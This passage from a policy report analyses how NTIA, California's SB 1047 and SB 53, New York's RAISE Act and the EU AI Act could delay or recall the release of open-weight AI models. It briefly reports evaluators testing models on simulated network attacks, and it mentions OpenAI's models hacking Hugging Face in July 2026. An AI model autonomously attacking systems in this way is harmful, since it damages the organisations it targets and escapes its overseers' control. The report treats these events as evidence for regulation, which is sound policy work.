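One objection to NTIA's approach is that if officials wait for clear proof that an open model is dangerous, they may get it only after people have used the model to cause harm. NTIA accepted that released weights can't be recalled, but argued that the evidence was insufficient to justify a ban and that a ban would prevent researchers from gathering more.

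NTIA's recommendation to monitor open models rather than restrict them was reasonable in July 2024, when the agency found no model that gave would-be weapon makers more help than a search engine. The case for it is much weaker now that open models can carry out complete simulated attacks. Testers can also gather a good deal of evidence before release, as they did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. An unnecessary two-month delay loses two months of benefits and perhaps some customers, but a release cannot be undone if it proves to be a mistake. This favours brief, compulsory testing over either a ban or monitoring alone.

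The other difficulty is speed. NTIA took about nine months to complete the study, roughly the 270 days Biden allowed. Open models now catch up with closed ones on hacking in four to seven months, so a government that ordered a similar study after a trigger would get the results too late.

### What survived the change of president

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), which removed the basis for the developers' reporting duties. In another order that month, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write a new action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

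NTIA's advice not to restrict weights lasted longer. The Biden administration followed it in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put export controls on the most powerful closed weights and exempted published ones. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further towards NTIA's third option. It left developers to decide whether to publish their weights and called on the government to create a supportive environment for open models.

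Competition with China is a large part of the reason. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) argues that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A government that accepts this argument will be reluctant to restrict an American open model.

The Commerce Department also continued monitoring through CAISI, its testing centre. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek. In a statement released by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the evaluation to the Action Plan and presented the results mainly as proof of American dominance. The centre has since tested a series of Chinese open models, and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by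 eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. These tests in effect measure the lead time on which NTIA's approach depends.

These tests are less useful for a pause when they are published after a model's release. Z.ai made GLM-5.2's weights available for anyone to download on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, three weeks later.

The evaluators were faster with Kimi K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights. They tested the model on 41 real flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious result, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

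They also had K3 attempt the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access.

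These results were preliminary and came from a selective set of tests, but they gave officials a useful picture of a near-frontier open model before its weights were due. The security firm Irregular found a similar pattern. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one of the firm's hacking benchmarks at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and K3 has now done so too.

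Federal evaluators can therefore do much of the collecting and evaluating that NTIA recommended, but they have no power to delay a release if they find something alarming. In August, the White House was preparing to bring open models into its testing framework, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), but participation would be voluntary.

### Whether the Defense Production Act could compel more than reports

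The act gives the president several powers, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes in detail. Title I lets him require companies to accept government contracts and prioritize them over other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to increase production. Title VII contains general provisions, including one for voluntary agreements with industry.

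None of these is an obvious way to stop a company from publishing a file. Title I can also affect how goods are distributed, but the president must first find that defence needs can't be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market and that the material is "scarce and critical", and published weights are not scarce.

Chips fit the wording better. The president might direct scarce computing capacity to defence work, leaving less for large training runs. This could slow the firm in case C, but it wouldn't affect the start-up in case B and would come too late for case A, where training is over. A court might also object if the defence work was only a pretext for a pause.

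The closest thing to a test came in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms. The company had refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, wrote that the answer depended on what the government demanded, and that the statute's ambiguities could favor either side. Some experts told AP that such a use would be unprecedented. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat, so no court ruled on it. Hegseth was also trying to make a company provide more AI, which is much closer to the act's purpose than making one withhold it.

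Congress may narrow Title I further. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president could declare an emergency over AI, but would have to defend that decision too. Most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that Trump invoked the act again on 22 October to expand petroleum capacity, which suggests those powers remain in force.

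The provision on voluntary agreements has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes. It can protect companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate on national defence under government supervision. That could matter in a pause, because rival developers who agree to delay products risk breaking competition law. US developers might use it to pause together within weeks if all were willing, but it couldn't bind a company that refused to join, and Z.ai would have little reason to sign.

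Compulsory reporting remains the most plausible use of the act. A new order could require developers to tell the government within days when a model crosses a danger threshold, and could require the same for large fine-tuning runs. The government may now depend on developers to volunteer this information, as OpenAI did about Astra.

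## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed, 2024 to 2026

While NTIA was finishing its study, California's legislature was debating a bill that would have banned some releases. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Both houses had passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill remains relevant to a pause because it directly addressed when a developer may publish a powerful model and who is responsible if somebody else alters it. California and New York have since passed weaker laws that largely avoid both issues.

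### What the final bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, with computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed in the four cases, 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, so the two conditions would have covered roughly the same models.

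The central rule forbade a developer to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". It applied to both published weights and hosted services. It also barred the developer from using such a model internally except to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law. A company that found critical hacking skills in an unreleased model might therefore have broken the law by using the model on its own software.

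The bill set a high bar for critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity.

SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. This resembles NTIA's marginal-risk test, except that other covered models didn't count as alternative sources. A developer couldn't excuse a dangerous release by showing that a rival's covered model gave the same instructions, but it could point to a rival's model trained with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP. The exclusion applied only to information, so it wouldn't have helped a developer whose model carried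 out attacks itself.

The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing unreasonable risks. To judge whether a developer had done so, a court would have looked at the quality of its safety protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how rigorously it investigated the risks, and how all this compared with the practice of companies with similarly powerful models. The comparison matters for a triggered pause because, once one company had found a danger and stopped, a rival that released an equally capable model without checking for it would have looked careless. One developer's finding would then have had legal consequences for the others, but it wouldn't have automatically stopped them.

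California's attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Nobody can recall published weights, so the state could probably have shown that any injury would be irreparable. It would have had more trouble proving that the risk was unreasonable.

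Courts can issue temporary orders within days, which is fast enough for a pause. But the attorney general would have had to sue developers one by one, with evidence about each model. If weights are speech, an order against publishing them would also be a prior restraint, and "unreasonable risk" is a much vaguer standard than the one in New Jersey's gun-file law. The bill set fines of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only where the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a $139 million training run, the maximum fines would be about $14 million and $42 million.

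Before training a covered model, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, as long as the developer controlled them. The developer had to describe in advance when it would do this. Operators of large computing clusters needed a similar ability to cut off customers who used enough computing to train a covered model. Hosts such as Hugging Face had no comparable duty, so once a developer had published a model's weights, an order against that developer would not by itself have removed copies on other companies' sites.

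Like Biden's reporting rule, which used the same 10^26 line, the bill would have missed cases A, B and C.

### How the open-source fight changed the bill

Wiener's original bill had no workable way to decide when a fine-tuned model stopped being the original developer's responsibility. It treated any modified copy as a derivative, and the only clear exception was for a model trained independently. A company could have trained a public model for longer than its original developer had, and the result would still have been a derivative. The definition of shutdown also referred to all copies and derivatives, without clearly limiting the duty to those the developer controlled. Open-source developers feared they would have to build a kill switch into every model they published.

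By June 2024 the bill set a compute threshold for fine-tuning. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, describes a version in which someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP became the developer of a new covered model. Fine-tuning with less compute produced a derivative of the original. The bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and from 2027 a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed the compute threshold.

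The committee assured open-source developers that they could "rest easy" because the bill required shutdown only for models that a developer controlled. But the June definition listed "a covered model" and, separately, "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer", so a literal reader could have applied the control condition only to derivatives. The final text added "controlled by a developer" to the first item too.

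The June version also let the attorney general seek an order to delete a covered model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat. In August, Wiener removed the explicit mentions of deletion and shutdown as remedies. The final bill allowed injunctions and any other relief a court thought appropriate, so a judge might still have ordered a company to delete its own copies.

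Wiener made several other concessions on 15 August. Calvin lists them:

- Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.
- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, and an existing agency took over its main tasks.
- Companies no longer risked perjury charges over their safety certificates.
- A fine-tuner had no duties unless it spent at least $10 million on computing, and no agency could lower that figure.

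At $2 per chip-hour, 3×10^25 FLOP costs about $42 million, so anyone who reached the compute threshold would already have passed the $10 million cost threshold. The cost threshold would have mattered if the agency had later lowered the compute threshold. Had the agency cut it to 10^24 FLOP, for example, a fine-tuner would still have needed to spend $10 million, which buys about 7×10^24 FLOP. The firm in case C would have spent roughly $5.6 million and the start-up in case B about $60, both below that amount.

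Calvin adds that people often don't know how much fine-tuning an open model has already had. The August text therefore counted only the fine-tuner's own computation. He expected ordinary legal principles to stop groups from splitting one big run into several small ones to stay under the threshold, but the bill contained no specific rule against it.

### Who answered for a small fine-tune

If a developer had published a covered model and an unrelated person had spent $500 removing its safeguards, that person would have had no duties under SB 1047, although criminal law and ordinary liability rules would still have applied. The June version clearly required the original developer to consider this risk, because a cheaply fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative of its model.

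The August amendments made this less clear. The final text defined a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which... exceeds ten million dollars". Under a literal reading, a $500 fine-tune was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. This was probably a drafting mistake. Another clause treated any copy modified by means unrelated to fine-tuning as a derivative, whatever the cost, so merging two models without new data could have produced a derivative even though a small fine-tune did not.

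Even on the literal reading, the original developer would have kept some responsibility. The bill required its safety protocol to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The release ban also depended on whether the covered model itself would "materially enable" a critical harm. If the developer knew that a few hundred dollars of training would turn its model into an effective tool for attacking power grids, it would have struggled to argue that publishing the weights was reasonable.

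SB 1047 addressed small fine-tunes by requiring the original developer to anticipate them before releasing the model. This is sensible because one known company can test for what thousands of anonymous people might do. But the requirement does nothing about models that are already public, and the bill gave the attorney general no power over a small fine-tuner who later adds a dangerous skill.

### The argument over liability for strangers

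Opponents thought it was unfair to hold developers responsible for other people's changes to their models. Meta wrote to Wiener in June 2024 that the bill would discourage open releases by exposing developers to liability for what others did with them. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He thought the law should regulate the bomb rather than the motor's manufacturer.

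In Fortune that August, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that developers can't predict every use of their models. She also warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might later shut down, and that universities would lose access to the open models they depend on. OpenAI also opposed the bill, mainly because it wanted the federal government to set the rules. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress among the opponents.

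The sponsors replied that a developer's responsibility depended on what it had contributed. Calvin gives the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. If the criminal could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not have caused or materially enabled the harm and would not be liable.

That answer helps the developer of a leading open model less than it seems to, because hardly anyone can build a $100 million model from scratch. Such a model will usually have contributed a great deal to whatever a fine-tuner makes from it. The defence would have worked much better for a developer whose model was no more capable than others already available, so the first company to publish weights at a new level of ability would have carried most of the legal risk.

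Ng's comparison also has a weakness. Motor manufacturers don't usually sell anything that can plan and carry out an attack by itself, and other laws restrict the explosives needed to make a motor part of a bomb. Hacking with a fine-tuned model requires no such controlled material.

The critics were right that SB 1047 would have burdened open developers more than closed ones, even though it gave both the same duties. Open developers can't correct a mistake after publishing a model, so a cautious lawyer would advise them to delay the release or keep the model closed. The bill's supporters could fairly answer that the heavier burden reflects a real difference in risk.

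Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, publicly supported the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments in July. After Wiener adopted many of them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom's veto message of 29 September 2024 hardly mentioned open weights. His main objection was that the bill selected models by cost and size. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that regulating only the biggest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether it operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He accepted that California might need to act before Congress did,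 but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems behave.

His point about size has held up, as Anthropic's figures below show. His objection about settings is weaker for open weights, because the developer can't know where people will use a model after publishing it. A rule based on the setting would apply to hospitals, banks and other users, but could do little about a criminal with a downloaded copy.

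### SB 53: publish a plan and follow it

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their recommendations in July 2025 to expand another bill, SB 53, into a transparency measure for the largest AI companies. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. SB 53 kept SB 1047's 10^26 threshold, which Newsom had criticised, but dropped the ban on dangerous releases.

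SB 53 requires a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model above the computation threshold. A smaller company that passes the threshold has to publish a simpler report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular standards for these documents and only required developers to explain whether and how they dealt with risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

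*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this as a way to gather evidence for later policies while letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions. The approach resembles NTIA's advice to monitor first. It doesn't let California block a release on the grounds that the model is too dangerous.

A developer can still break the law by violating its own plan. If the plan promises not to publish weights above a certain danger level, publishing them anyway could lead to a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. That is less than 1% of the cost of a $139 million training run. A developer can also rewrite its plan if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

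The shutdown requirement also became weaker. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down models under their control, while the Assembly committee's 2025 proposal would have required them only to disclose whether they could.

SB 53's incident rules also have a large gap, since they didn't cover the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Wiener called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours if the models were above its threshold, because it covered autonomous behaviour and failures of control that increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

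### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not yet help with a pause that began in December 2026. The state opened its registration website for developers on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

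The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill closer to SB 53. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the act uses the same thresholds as SB 53, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million, and requires large developers to register and publish a safety framework. All developers above the computation threshold must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

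Those incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, but they may not cover a laboratory's discovery that an unreleased model has become dangerous, the event most likely to trigger a pause. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, that also takes effect in 2027.

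### How the new laws treat fine-tuning and open weights

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP counts compute from the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If a developer trains a model with 8×10^25 FLOP and then uses another 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the law applies.

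Someone who slightly alters a very large public model does not appear to be a "frontier developer", even though the combined computing total is already over the threshold. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the definition covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. This most naturally means that a fine-tuner must supply more than 10^26 FLOP itself. None of the fine-tuners in the four cases comes close, and New York's amended law probably leaves them out for the same reason.

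Neither law exempts open models or imposes extra duties on their developers. SB 53 treats a model as deployed when its developer makes it available for other people to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights requires the same report as launching a hosted service. New York requires developers to report thefts of weights that lead to death or injury. This rule affects closed developers more, because weights that are already public cannot be stolen.

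During a pause, officials could use the two laws to learn what a developer had promised and how it had tested a model, and the attorney general could seek a fine if the developer broke its promises. Neither law would let an official stop case A's release next week, and case A's model is too small for either law to cover.

### Most Claude models fall below the line

That last problem is much bigger than one hypothetical case. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses how laboratories might agree on limits for new models, but the figures also undermine the threshold in every law described above.

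Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage (quoted in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). The low numbers therefore don't come from leaving that training out. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI training runs, points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed 10^26, and he thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably do.

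If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a safety plan. But a Claude model below the threshold isn't legally a "frontier model", so the law doesn't require a report on it, however capable it is. The law wouldn't apply at all to a company that never trained a model above 10^26 operations. That could include an open-weight developer that copied the latest efficiency gains and published a model about as capable as one of Anthropic's smaller releases.

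More efficient training makes this more likely every year. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 give about three times as much progress for the same computation. If he's right, a developer could now use 10^26 FLOP to match a model that recently needed 3×10^26. Case A's 5×10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold Biden set in 2023, could plausibly produce a model near the frontier in late 2026.

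California could lower its threshold. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature has to adopt them. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover case A but not case C, because that firm used only 4×10^24 FLOP of its own. The EU compares a fine-tuner's computation with the original model's.

SB 1047 would have let an agency lower the computation threshold by regulation from 2027, which is quicker than passing a new law. But the bill also set a minimum training cost of $100 million. Case A's training costs about $69 million at $2 per chip-hour, so its developer would have stayed outside the bill however far the agency lowered the threshold. The cost minimum reassured small companies in 2024, but it would have prevented regulators from extending coverage as training became cheaper.

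Kaplan's article considers another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. It would catch an efficient model that a computation threshold misses. But because it is measured before reinforcement learning, it would also miss a hacking skill that a fine-tuner added at that stage. That supports NTIA's approach of using computation only as a first filter, before looking at measured abilities. A threshold of 10^26 operations is now too high even for a first filter.

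### Proposals for 2027

Newsom's position has changed considerably since he vetoed SB 1047. On 18 November 2026 he recommended a power to order the immediate shutdown of dangerous models in an emergency, along with compulsory standards and independent testing during training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

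In New York, a proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed firms and might limit how much computing power AI companies can use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Such a limit could slow the firm in case C but would do little to slow the start-up in case B.

California's shutdown power would be faster than SB 1047's route through the courts if officials could issue the order themselves. As described, though, it depends on companies having protocols to shut down their own models, so it wouldn't reach downloaded copies. To stop an open release, the legislature would also have to let officials forbid publication while testers examined the model, and apply that power to models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Congress could still pre-empt state AI laws first.

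## The EU AI Act: the open-source exemption, its limits and the power to withdraw a model, 2024 to 2026

The European Commission, the EU's executive, already has a power that Newsom has only recommended for California. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to tell a developer to restrict an AI model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and to fine a developer that doesn't comply. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, gives the Commission this power and applies in all member states. The Act exempts open-source developers from some duties unless their models are among the most capable, but no open general-purpose model is exempt from recall.

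The Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises providers. Someone who fine-tunes a model usually becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third as much computation as the original training.

### Two exemptions for open-source AI

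The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applications, and a model is the trained component inside it. Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems from the whole Act unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans or are subject to its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. The exemption is little help to a company that publishes weights, because the duties attached to a model still apply when somebody builds the model into a system.

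Models have a narrower exemption, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). It concerns general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. The Commission publishes the current text of the Act article by article, and Article 53 requires the provider of such a model to do four things:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their products
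- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

An open-source provider is exempt from the first two obligations and from Article 54, which requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

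These duties are mostly paperwork, and none of them would stop a dangerous release. The lack of a representative matters more, because it leaves the AI Office with nobody in Europe to contact about a foreign developer's model.

Some specialised models fall outside these rules altogether. The Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model is that it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks doesn't qualify, however much computation it took, and the Commission gives the example of a chess-playing model trained with 10^24 FLOP. By the same reasoning, the biological design tools that worried NTIA would probably be excluded, and so might a model that could only find software flaws.

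### What counts as open source

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and instructions for using it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. According to the Commission, a licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, prohibits redistribution, or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get a further licence.

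A developer can keep the exemption while forbidding uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. It may also check who is downloading the model, if it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. It could therefore ban the use of its model for hacking and verify every downloader. But it would lose the exemption if its licence forbade all fine-tuning during a pause, because the exemption requires that people be free to modify the model.

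Charging for the model also ends the exemption. The Commission counts several indirect charges, such as:

- free academic use combined with a fee for commercial use
- support contracts that users must buy to get access
- hosting the model only on the developer's own site, where users pay or see advertisements
- collecting personal data from users for anything beyond the model's security.

A company that gives away its weights can also sell optional services, such as hosted access to the same model, without losing the open-source exemption. Many open-weight developers make money this way.

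### When an open model loses the exemption

A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which under the Act means a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyber offence among these risks, along with loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. A finding like OpenAI's on Astra would clearly concern a risk that the Act covers.

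A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and autonomy, and the number of people and businesses using it.

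The presumption begins at a tenth of the computation threshold that California and New York chose, so it should cover many of the efficient models that their laws miss. It would still miss some models, for example one with 70 billion parameters trained with 6.3×10^24 FLOP.

The Commission counts nearly all the computation that contributes to a model's abilities, including any used to generate private training data that the developer then discarded. A developer that merges several models must add up the computation that went into each one, so merging doesn't avoid the threshold. But a developer that distils a larger model needn't count the computation used to train it. A distilled model could therefore be much more capable than one would expect from its official total, and the Commission would have to designate it individually.

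The Commission could instead lower the threshold through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers the legislature has given it. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, so this is too slow for an emergency unless both agree early not to object.

The definition of high-impact capabilities is awkward for a pause because it is relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the standard to rise as those models improve. If closed models pulled far ahead, the developer of an open model that had just reached last year's danger level could argue that the model was not among the most advanced, even though it could do as much damage as a model at that level could a year earlier. The developer would still have to overcome the presumption, and the Commission could still designate the model because of its impact.

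### Notification and the extra duties

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has met or will meet the threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. It accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure.

In the notification, the developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. It must provide the evidence, and all the duties still apply while the Commission decides. The argument can't rest on promised safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. If the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and a short pause would probably be over by then.

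Open models above the line have the same duties as closed ones:

| Duty | Ordinary open-source model | Open-source systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes |
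| Notifying the Commission | No | Yes |
| Testing the model and reducing systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | Yes |

The representative must keep the technical documentation for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the law. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office.

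The duty to reduce risks is the hardest one for an open developer to meet. It lasts for the model's whole life. A closed developer can add filters or block users when a problem appears, but an open developer has to do nearly all its risk reduction before release. Most of the leading developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The code commits them to release a model only if they consider its systemic risks acceptable. This is close to SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, except that the developer makes the first judgement.

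### From an alert to a recall

An investigation can begin with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel has to describe the facts and its reasons, but it doesn't have to prove the danger. The European Commission can also start an investigation on its own initiative, and companies that build products on a model can complain to it if they think the model's developer has broken the rules.

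The Commission would normally ask for documents and information first. Under Article 91, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer beforehand, but doesn't have to.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this when the developer's documents aren't enough to show whether the developer has obeyed the law, or to investigate the dangers of a systemic-risk model. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model and its source code.

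Under Article 93, the Commission can then request measures from a developer where "necessary and appropriate". It can ask the developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, or to take steps to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Only the requirement to reduce risk comes with an explicit standard of evidence. On a literal reading, the Commission could ask for a withdrawal before it had finished an evaluation. That would be open to legal challenge, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a court would probably not accept less evidence for a withdrawal than for a milder safeguard. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, a law firm's page on developers' procedural rights, quotes a passage from the Act's preamble that presents withdrawal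 and recall as ways to enforce a developer's obligations. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case if it could name an obligation the developer had broken, such as testing for hacking skills.

The preamble also gives developers the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product safety. Under that regulation, an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but in an urgent case it can act first and hear the company afterwards. The AI Act sets no time limit for the evaluation. British and American testers published preliminary results within a week of Kimi K3's launch, so a determined AI Office could plausibly go from first tests to a withdrawal request in about a month. That is much shorter than the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones on cyber skills.

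A developer could challenge the request in the EU's courts, but bringing a case doesn't automatically suspend a Commission measure. The EU also lacks the strong American presumption against prior restraints. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does protect free expression and the freedom to run a business, and the Commission would have to show that any limit on them was proportionate.

Article 93 describes the Commission's measures as requests, but Article 101 allows it to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores one. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €100 billion in sales, that is €3 billion. For any company with less than €500 million in sales, it is €15 million, which a well-funded start-up might be willing to pay for a high-profile release. Before imposing a fine, the Commission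 must share its preliminary findings with the company and hear its response, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The threat of a fine can deter a release, but the fine itself would come long after the weights had spread.

If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the danger, for example by delaying publication of the weights, the Commission can instead make that commitment binding and close the matter. This is probably the fastest way to get a legally binding delay from a cooperative developer.

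### Whether the Commission can act before a release

The biggest legal uncertainty in these powers is whether the Commission can stop an open model before its release.

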